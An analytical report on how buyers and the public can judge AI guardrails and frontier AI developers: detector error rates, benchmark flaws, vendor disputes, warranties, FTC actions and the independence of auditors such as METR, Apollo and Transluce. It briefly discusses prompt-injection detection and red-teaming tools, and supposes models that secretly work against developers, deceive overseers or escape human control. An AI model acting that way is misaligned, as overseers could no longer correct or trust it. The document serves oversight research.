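The vendor could have tested this detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. The detector would have caught 990 attacks and raised ten false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would have been real. That share is lower for the airline only because attacks are far rarer in its traffic than in the test. A single "accuracy" figure is even more misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the airline's requests correctly.

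For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000. The airline can check a claim like that itself by running 30,000 ordinary messages through the guardrail. If it sees no false alarms, it can be about 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000. It can't check the claim about attacks in the same way, because it has few real attacks to try and doesn't know which ones it has missed.

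That difference may affect what vendors choose to improve. Passengers complain when a guardrail blocks an ordinary question, so customers notice false alarms and can leave over them. Missed attacks are much less visible. A vendor that has to choose between reducing false alarms and catching more attacks will be tempted to make its detector less sensitive.

### Misses and false alarms in recent tests

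*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft, 2026) tested three freely available guardrail models on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, prompt injection, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless messages. The last two columns below apply its error rates to the airline's million requests with 100 attacks.

| Guardrail model | Cases missed | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms |
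|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (IBM) | 59% | 10% | 41 | About 100,000 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 46% | 7% | 54 | About 70,000 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 49% | 6% | 51 | About 60,000 |

These results are far from 99% and 1%, but they are averages that weight every dataset equally, and some datasets contain attacks that a given model may never have been trained to catch. An airline's messages would also be more uniform than the test data. The models are proxies for commercial guardrails, which Faulkner and colleagues didn't test and which may do better. Microsoft sells its own guardrail, so it isn't a neutral tester, but the datasets are public and others can repeat the tests.

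Many companies promise not to let staff read customers' messages, so nobody can check the guardrail's decisions for mistakes. In the same paper, Faulkner and colleagues gave a separate language model ten worked examples and asked it to judge whether each decision was correct. It judged 84% of the IBM guardrail's decisions correctly, whereas always trusting the guardrail would have been right 58% of the time. Across the three guardrails, the best methods of this kind could select a subset, 38% to 52% of decisions, in which only 15% were wrong. That error rate is too high to rely on these methods unsupervised, but they would show an airline that its guardrail was doing badly.

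A guardrail can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) studies compliance detectors, the guardrails that companies use to check AI output against written rules. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400 days. The guardrail correctly reports a violation, but it still reports one when the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or remove it.

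Some of the detectors never receive the rule, so they can't follow it. One that does receive it identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. If the airline raised its refund limit from $400 to $600, a guardrail with this fault might keep blocking $500 refunds. Models that reasoned step by step avoided the problem, but they take longer to answer.

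Published benchmarks often don't show buyers whether a guardrail works. Sadhu and colleagues found that on four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a simple program could score well by looking at which words appeared in each case, without seeing the rule. A vendor could honestly advertise a high score on any of those four for a product that ignores its customers' policies. A buyer such as an airline can run a better test in an afternoon by reversing one of its own rules and checking whether the guardrail's decisions reverse too.

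Settings matter as much as the choice of product. On one set of compliance cases, Qwen3Guard scored 0.16 out of 1 at its default threshold and 0.80 after the researchers reset the threshold using a few labelled examples. The score combines the share of violations a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A critic could accurately cite the lower score, and the vendor the higher one.

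Defenses of all kinds tend to do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of test cases, so a benchmark score is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

### NSS Labs and its dispute with CrowdStrike

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, attacked security products under controlled conditions and sold the results to buyers of those products. In early 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop the lab from publishing a comparison that included its Falcon product, alleging that the lab had obtained the software improperly, broken the terms of use and run a faulty test. A federal judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the comparison, which gave Falcon a poor rating.

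NSS Labs filed its own suit in 2018, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, of conspiring to restrict independent tests. CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019. The lab withdrew its 2017 findings on Falcon, saying its test was incomplete and it hadn't properly configured the product to block attacks. It dropped the rest of its case by the end of that year.

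NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. Debate Security's study, published the same month, listed NSS Labs among the laboratories already doing the kind of work the study recommended.

The lab's admission about the configuration suggests that the vendor's complaint was at least partly legitimate, and Qwen3Guard's scores show how much a setting can change a result. But the correction took two years, and by then Falcon had changed so much that neither version of the findings was useful to buyers. The dispute also showed other testers that a bad review could lead to an expensive lawsuit. Testing continued, and a former chief executive of the lab started CyberRatings.org, a nonprofit that does similar work. But when the lab closed, buyers lost a tester that sold its reports to them and so had less reason to please vendors.

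### Vendors that left MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the American government, replays the known methods of a real group of attackers against each product and publishes what the product detected. According to Debate Security, 21 vendors took part in the round held in late 2019. They knew in advance which group MITRE would imitate, so they could prepare. MITRE did not score the products or name a winner.

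MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors do it themselves, and after most rounds several have claimed to have come first. A careful buyer could still check the published records to see which steps of the attack each product missed. From 2024, MITRE also looked at false alarms, which made it harder for a product to do well by flagging everything.

About 30 vendors took part in the evaluation in 2022, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted their engineers to spend the time on product development. All three had publicised strong results from the previous round, so fear of a bad score is not an obvious explanation. Preparing for the evaluation takes a lot of work, and another near-perfect result may not bring in many new customers. Vendors can leave a voluntary test when it stops being useful to them, even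 if it is still useful to buyers.

MITRE's evaluations cover products that protect ordinary computers, so they never measured guardrails. But SentinelOne owns Prompt Security and Palo Alto Networks owns Protect AI, so the organisers of a similar public evaluation for AI safety tools would need to persuade these same companies to stay in it.

### Contracts that restrict published tests

A customer that tests a product carefully may not be free to share the results. Software licences have restricted published comparisons since the 1980s, when Oracle's database did badly on a benchmark run by the computer scientist David DeWitt. Oracle responded by banning customers from publishing such results, and lawyers still call these terms DeWitt clauses.

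In 2002, New York's attorney general challenged Network Associates, which then owned McAfee's antivirus products, for telling customers that they could not publish reviews or test results without its consent. A state court ruled in 2003 that the wording was deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. The decision helped reviewers of that company's products but did not outlaw such clauses in general, and in 2017 CrowdStrike relied on its own terms of use against NSS Labs.

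Some vendors now let customers publish tests of their products, but only on certain conditions. AWS's service terms require customers to include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and to let AWS test the customer's own products in return. Those terms are reasonable for an airline, which has no guardrail product of its own, but a competing vendor would have to let AWS test its guardrail too.

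Before it signs, the airline should check the contract for a DeWitt clause, which restricts publishing test results, and ask for the right to share its results at least with other customers. Many security chiefs rely on their peers, so a clause that stops a few careful testers from sharing results could deprive many other buyers of the only measurements available to them.

### Warranties

A warranty can let buyers tell good tools from bad ones without testing them, because it costs more to offer on a bad one. Suppose a vendor promises to pay $1 million if its guardrail lets a serious attack through. A good guardrail fails in 1% of years, so the promise costs its vendor an average of $10,000 a year. A weak one fails in 10% of years, which raises the average to $100,000. If the airline pays $100,000 a year for a guardrail with this warranty, the good guardrail's vendor earns $20,000 after its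 other costs of $70,000. The weak guardrail's vendor has other costs of only $10,000, but it still loses $10,000, so it won't offer the warranty.

Exclusions can stop a warranty from distinguishing careful vendors from careless ones. If the warranty excludes nine in ten failures, it costs a careless vendor only $10,000 a year. The vendor then earns $80,000 per customer and can afford to offer the same warranty as everyone else.

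Real warranties have many exclusions. Woods and Moore examined 15 of them in *Cyber warranties* (2020). Ten promised only to repair or replace a faulty product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits between $10,000 and $5 million. One monitoring company paid only for breaches by the most sophisticated attackers, although simpler attacks should be easier to detect. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties, so the airline itself would have had to pay a customer like Jake Moffatt.

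Woods and Moore conclude that warranties shift little risk to vendors but restrain their marketing. A company that has to list what it won't pay for reveals the limits of its product, and a buyer who reads the list can trust the remaining marketing claims more. For guardrails, this disclosure may be more valuable than the transfer of risk. For example, the airline would benefit from knowing that attacks in languages other than English were excluded, even if it never filed a claim under the warranty.

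A later study, *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), looked for signs that warranties go with better products. It found 14 vendors that had announced warranties since 2014, and compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and servers. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 out of 5 stars, and the others averaged 4.46. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the ratings measure satisfaction, and customers can judge a vendor's support staff far more easily than how many attacks its product missed.

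George Kurtz of CrowdStrike said in 2022 that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition, which sells the cyber insurance that customers might buy instead, treats this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. The lack of payouts could also mean that the product worked, or that customers who suffered a breach didn't meet the warranty's conditions. Woods was working at Coalition when he published his 2023 study, although the study is fairly favorable to warranties.

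A warranty also depends on the company's ability to honor it, so when a startup offers one, the airline should ask whether an insurer backs it. That backing is becoming easier to arrange, since *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes a decade in which companies developed many new ways to pass on cyber risk, from reinsurance to catastrophe bonds. An insurer that has to pay for failures also has a reason to check whether the guardrail works.

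### Action against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make claims they can't support. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sold scanners that used AI to find weapons on people entering schools and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that, unlike ordinary metal detectors, its scanners would find weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the FTC, the scanners missed some weapons and stopped pupils over laptops and other school supplies.

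In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, and used it to stab another student. The FTC alleged that when staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half of its alarms were false. The school faced the same choice as an airline adjusting its guardrail, except that it learned of the missed weapon through a stabbing.

Evolv settled without paying a fine. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims about what its scanners could do, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The right to cancel probably helped those schools more than a fine would have, because many had signed multi-year contracts. But the settlement came two years after the stabbing. In that much time, a guardrail vendor might replace its detector several times, and the customers who relied on the original claim might already have left.

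In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance, and that the company had trained it mainly on academic writing. Workado had to stop making the claim unless it had evidence for it, and to notify its customers.

Both cases depended on specific promises that somebody could compare with a test or an incident. Neither order required the company to make a better detector. A guardrail vendor can reduce its risk of facing such a case by calling its product "advanced" or "enterprise-grade" and publishing no detection rate. The airline can partly make up for this by having the vendor put its detection and false-alarm rates in the contract, along with the test that produced them. It could then cancel over a false figure without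 waiting for the FTC.

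## Whether assessors can be independent of the companies they assess

An airline that can't test a guardrail thoroughly has to trust an assessor that can. The assessor often depends on the company it assesses, which may pay it, own it, or decide what it can see. The results can then be too favorable even if everyone is honest.

A company that pays for its own audit can bias the result through its choice of auditor. Suppose a vendor's security falls slightly short of a standard that leaves room for judgment, and each honest auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. If the vendor can sound out five auditors and hire the most lenient, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An airline buying from the vendor sees only the report the vendor paid for.

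A company that owns its assessor gets more practice at the test than its competitors do. Suppose two developers' models each fail 10% of a red-teaming tool's attacks. One developer buys the tool, runs it every night and fixes what it finds, until its model fails only 2%. The tool's report is accurate, but it makes that model look five times as safe as the other, even though both may still fail 10% of the attacks the tool doesn't include.

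An assessor that relies on a company for access sees only what the company agrees to show it. If it hopes to be invited back, it may decide borderline cases in the company's favor, and outsiders can't check how borderline they were.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

OpenAI announced on March 9, 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the price. Promptfoo had 23 employees, but more than 350,000 developers had used its red-teaming software, according to its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The deal gave one model developer control of a tool that many large companies use to test its competitors' models.

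OpenAI (2026) promised in its announcement to keep building the open-source project and to put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, but made no promise there about other companies' models. The founders wrote that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", and D'Angelo repeated this in a post quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. The founders now work for OpenAI, so they can keep that promise only as long as OpenAI lets them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* advised companies that use Promptfoo with several AI providers to assess their lock-in immediately.

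The promises have held so far, and Promptfoo is still open source. After the purchase, its project page still offered side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and listed Anthropic as a user. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) dates the latest release to October 25 and the latest code change to November 9, eight months after the announcement. But it is too early to call Promptfoo's continuity a success, because LLM Guard also improved in its first months under Protect AI, and its last release came nearly 16 months after that purchase.

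Promptfoo's open licence protects customers better against neglect than against bias. Anyone can read the code that runs on their own machine, but Promptfoo's cloud service writes many of the attacks, and OpenAI now controls that service. If OpenAI's engineers spent more time on attacks that work against Claude than on attacks that work against OpenAI's models, customers would struggle to notice. There is no sign that the engineers have done this.

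An airline choosing between the two developers' models can protect itself by also testing them with a second tool. Some alternatives have a similar problem, since NVIDIA maintains garak, Microsoft maintains PyRIT and Tencent maintains A.I.G., and all three companies build AI models. But Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and AgentDojo from the university ETH Zurich. If the same model does better in both Promptfoo and Inspect, the airline can worry less about who owns Promptfoo. If the results conflict, it should read the individual attacks before choosing.

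Once Frontier has built-in red-teaming, an airline that builds its agent there would get the model, the platform and the tests from one company. The tests could still find many faults, but the airline shouldn't present the results to a regulator as an outside assessment.

### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

Before signing with a guardrail startup, the airline will probably ask for a SOC 2 report. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the startup protects customers' data, including who can log in to its servers and how quickly departing employees lose access. A Type 1 report covers the design of these controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. Neither type measures how many attacks the guardrail catches.

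The startup chooses the auditor and pays for the report. It often also pays for software that gathers the evidence, such as settings and access records. Delve, which sold such software, had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the process normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised the result in days.

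A startup with a large customer waiting to sign wants its audit done quickly. The customer may not object, because its purchasing department often needs only a report to put on file. Oliver complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 had already become "a checkbox exercise". If he is right, an auditor who spends twice as long on the work has trouble charging for the extra time.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved reports without checking them. According to ComplianceHub, the accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' draft audit reports. The best-known figure, from WeMoral, is that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. DeepDelver also alleged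 that many of Delve's advertised connections to clients' systems were really manual uploads, such as screenshots.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain some of the similarity, because SOC 2 reports share a lot of wording and drafts would share even more. But they wouldn't excuse writing a conclusion before the auditor had tested anything. Dated files and the auditors' testimony would be better evidence of whether that happened than a count of similar reports.

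WeMoral reports that Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it and that a class action followed. The lawsuit doesn't confirm the allegations. Some of the coverage also calls for caution, since Inc. names the AI startup Lovable among the clients leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it isn't a customer.

Even if Delve disproves every accusation, a business like this can make auditors dependent on the company that sells the software. Suppose a compliance platform sends an auditor 400 clients a year, each paying $3,000. Failing ten of them and losing their fees would cost the auditor $30,000. If the platform then sent all its clients elsewhere, the auditor would lose $1.2 million. No single client could put that much pressure on the auditor, and the platform might never have to make the threat explicitly.

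IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be held liable. The airline should therefore ask who introduced the startup to its auditor and how long the audit took. An auditor can't honestly finish a Type 2 report covering six months of controls in a week if the startup only began keeping records that week.

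### Gray Swan as both tester and vendor

Some companies sell both tests and protection. According to Agent Security Index, the security startup Gray Swan sells Shade, which tests agents continuously, and Cygnal, which protects them while they run. Gray Swan also runs a public Arena, where people compete to make AI models misbehave.

OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, from early 2025, included tests in Gray Swan's public Arena, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 later that year included tests with Gray Swan's Shade. Both developers are therefore at least partners of Gray Swan and probably customers. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its Safety and Security Committee.

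These ties could affect any model comparison Gray Swan publishes, even if no one changes a score. A developer that has used Shade knows something about how Gray Swan builds tests and can train its models accordingly. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to publish alarming results, because they help sell Cygnal.

An assessor's ties to the companies it assesses would matter most where scores were close. If one model failed 4% of the tests and another failed 5%, a different choice of tests might reverse their ranking, but it would be unlikely to close a gap between 4% and 50%. A buyer could reasonably use such results to avoid the worst models, but not to choose among the best.

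### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, takes no payment from Anthropic but needs its permission to see anything confidential. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

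*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

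METR's November 5 report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

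METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", a far broader category than those in the October announcement. The work began in August, so it may have been done under older terms. The next report should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It could also share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore learn METR's opinion and how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR reasoned well.

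Access has already produced information that the public wouldn't otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower figure.

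METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

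METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is good evidence that it doesn't just repeat what Anthropic wants to hear. It is weaker evidence of how METR would act if a finding threatened a major product launch and METR's own future access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

Members of the British Parliament have had less success than METR. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the information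 but doesn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

His request suggests a practical way to check an assessor, which is to have a second group of experts read the same evidence under the same secrecy rules. If they reached the same conclusion, the public would have more reason to trust that conclusion without seeing any trade secrets.

### OpenAI's four assessors

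A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside teams to work inside the company. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

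| Arrangement | Length and access | What the developer can keep from the public | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and facts known only from staff unless OpenAI confirms them | How the gaps limit its conclusions |
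| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with access to selected models and tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But if, for example, an employee tells Apollo that the company dropped a test after a bad result, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether awkward facts are published. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which should discourage frequent refusals.

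Transluce is a nonprofit and isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. The most serious restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its overseers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board but couldn't publish the result. An unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale, so the public could miss the most important findings.

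METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed. It can't use this work to judge OpenAI's safety practices as a whole.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, has a different role. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A startup that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has refused one approach.

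OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible if a report would reveal a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixed it. For other findings, a delay does more harm when developers release models more often. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, a report that appears three months late may describe a model that most customers are about to stop using.

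Mowshowitz welcomes the program but writes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its own pilot falls short of that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can't provide that, though OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

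### Disclosure, accreditation and inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for assessing the most advanced developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. In the earlier example with five auditors, the company would find it much harder to hide the four it rejected if it had to publish the name of every auditor it approached.

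The paper also defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper treats the lowest level as the best of current practice, recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Labeling audits by level would help an airline's lawyers, who might otherwise assume that an "independent audit" had ruled out deception when it had mostly checked the developer's own documents.

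The paper's listed authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. These organisations could all gain work from the proposal, although being listed doesn't mean that an author endorses every claim. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which would probably affect these same organisations.

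Transluce already plans to report its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that the standard also requires evaluators to publish their rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. If every assessor used the same form, readers could compare a six-week pilot with employee-like access without piecing the terms together from blog posts.

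Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation program for auditors and a nonprofit body that would inspect them and could revoke their accreditation. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. SOC 2 suggests that both accreditation and inspection are necessary. Accountants already need a licence to issue SOC 2 reports, and if DeepDelver's allegations are true, that requirement didn't stop firms from approving hundreds of reports they hadn't checked. An inspector who compared 20 of those reports would probably have noticed the repeated typing error.

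It is less clear what an AI auditor would have to know to earn accreditation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe standard training and accreditation as still at an early stage. They built an assurance method with interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation system, and had six experts review it. The method is a reasonable start for ordinary business systems, and something similar might work for the airline's agent.

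Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors yet have much to check the most advanced models against. Developers don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accredited auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it claimed to run, but would have to use personal judgment to decide whether those tests were any good. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, which is hard to reconcile with redactions on the scale of Anthropic's.

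### Letting somebody else choose the auditor

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

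For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer hide it.

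A similar system for AI would collect fees from developers and let a public body choose each developer's auditor, so an auditor's next contract would no longer depend on a favorable report. Auditors would still need access to developers' files, so the law would have to require developers to cooperate.

Two other differences make the Indian result harder to copy. An inspector's reading can be checked by measuring the same chimney again, but an AI assessment is harder to check because experts can disagree in good faith about the same evidence. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas only a few organisations can currently assess the most advanced AI, and their staff often know people at the developers. Choosing at random from so few assessors would do little to reduce the influence of those ties.

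The method looks more promising for guardrails. Many security testers could run a fixed set of attacks, and a second tester could repeat some of them to catch carelessness. New attacks for each round would make it harder for vendors to train on the test.

### Nonprofit and public testing

A nonprofit can refuse money from the companies it assesses if somebody else pays. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of incidents. Donors can create conflicts too, particularly if they own shares in an AI developer, but an assessor with several donors can keep operating if it loses one. Outside funding also doesn't give an assessor access that a developer refuses to grant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such assessments may be of little use if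 their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

Guardrails have attracted much less of this support, although testing them would be cheaper. The sample from Prompt Security's directory suggested that about 57 vendors might be able to replace the airline's guardrail. At $300,000 per trusted test, assessing them all once would cost about $17 million, less than a quarter of METR's recent commitments. These figures are rough, and the tests would need repeating because vendors update their detectors so often, but a foundation or a few governments could afford the testing.

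A public tester could also buy guardrails as an ordinary customer instead of waiting for vendors to volunteer. Vendors then couldn't withdraw the way Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did from MITRE's evaluation. The tester would need the legal right to publish its results, because a vendor's contract might forbid publication.

### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. SB 315 is the first state law in America to require these audits, and it gives auditors customers who can't choose to go without an audit.

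The amount of work may be modest. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads, an audit of that size costs $800,000. Ten developers each buying one audit a year would spend $8 million, enough to employ about 20 auditors. That could support two or three good specialist firms, or one part of a large accounting firm, but not a crowded market of startups.

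A developer that only wants to satisfy the law might prefer to hire one auditor for three months, at a cost of $100,000. A more careful audit would cost $700,000 more and be more likely to find something embarrassing. A penalty for poor audits can make the cheap audit the worse deal only if a regulator rechecks some of them. If the regulator rechecks one audit in 20 and always recognises a poor one, the penalty has to exceed $14 million.

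This assumes, too harshly, that developers care only about cost. Anthropic and OpenAI invited assessors in before Illinois required it, and a developer can learn from a careful audit and use it to reassure customers or insurers. But the developers who volunteered probably needed the requirement least. Guaranteed demand would help careful auditors hire and train people, but it would help cheap ones just as much unless regulators inspect the audits or choose the auditors.

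A yearly audit, like a yearly AIUC-1 certificate, can soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An auditor could list those assumptions on the first page so that customers could see when a new release had made the audit out of date. The list could include the model versions covered and the monitoring in place.

Startups that sell guardrails aren't large frontier developers, so the Illinois requirement won't produce audits of their products. Their customers could create the same demand by requiring audits in their contracts. If ten airlines agreed to buy only guardrails that had passed a test by an assessor they chose together, and split the $300,000 cost of testing each of five vendors, each airline would pay $150,000. The vendors would neither choose nor pay the assessor, and the airlines would own the results.
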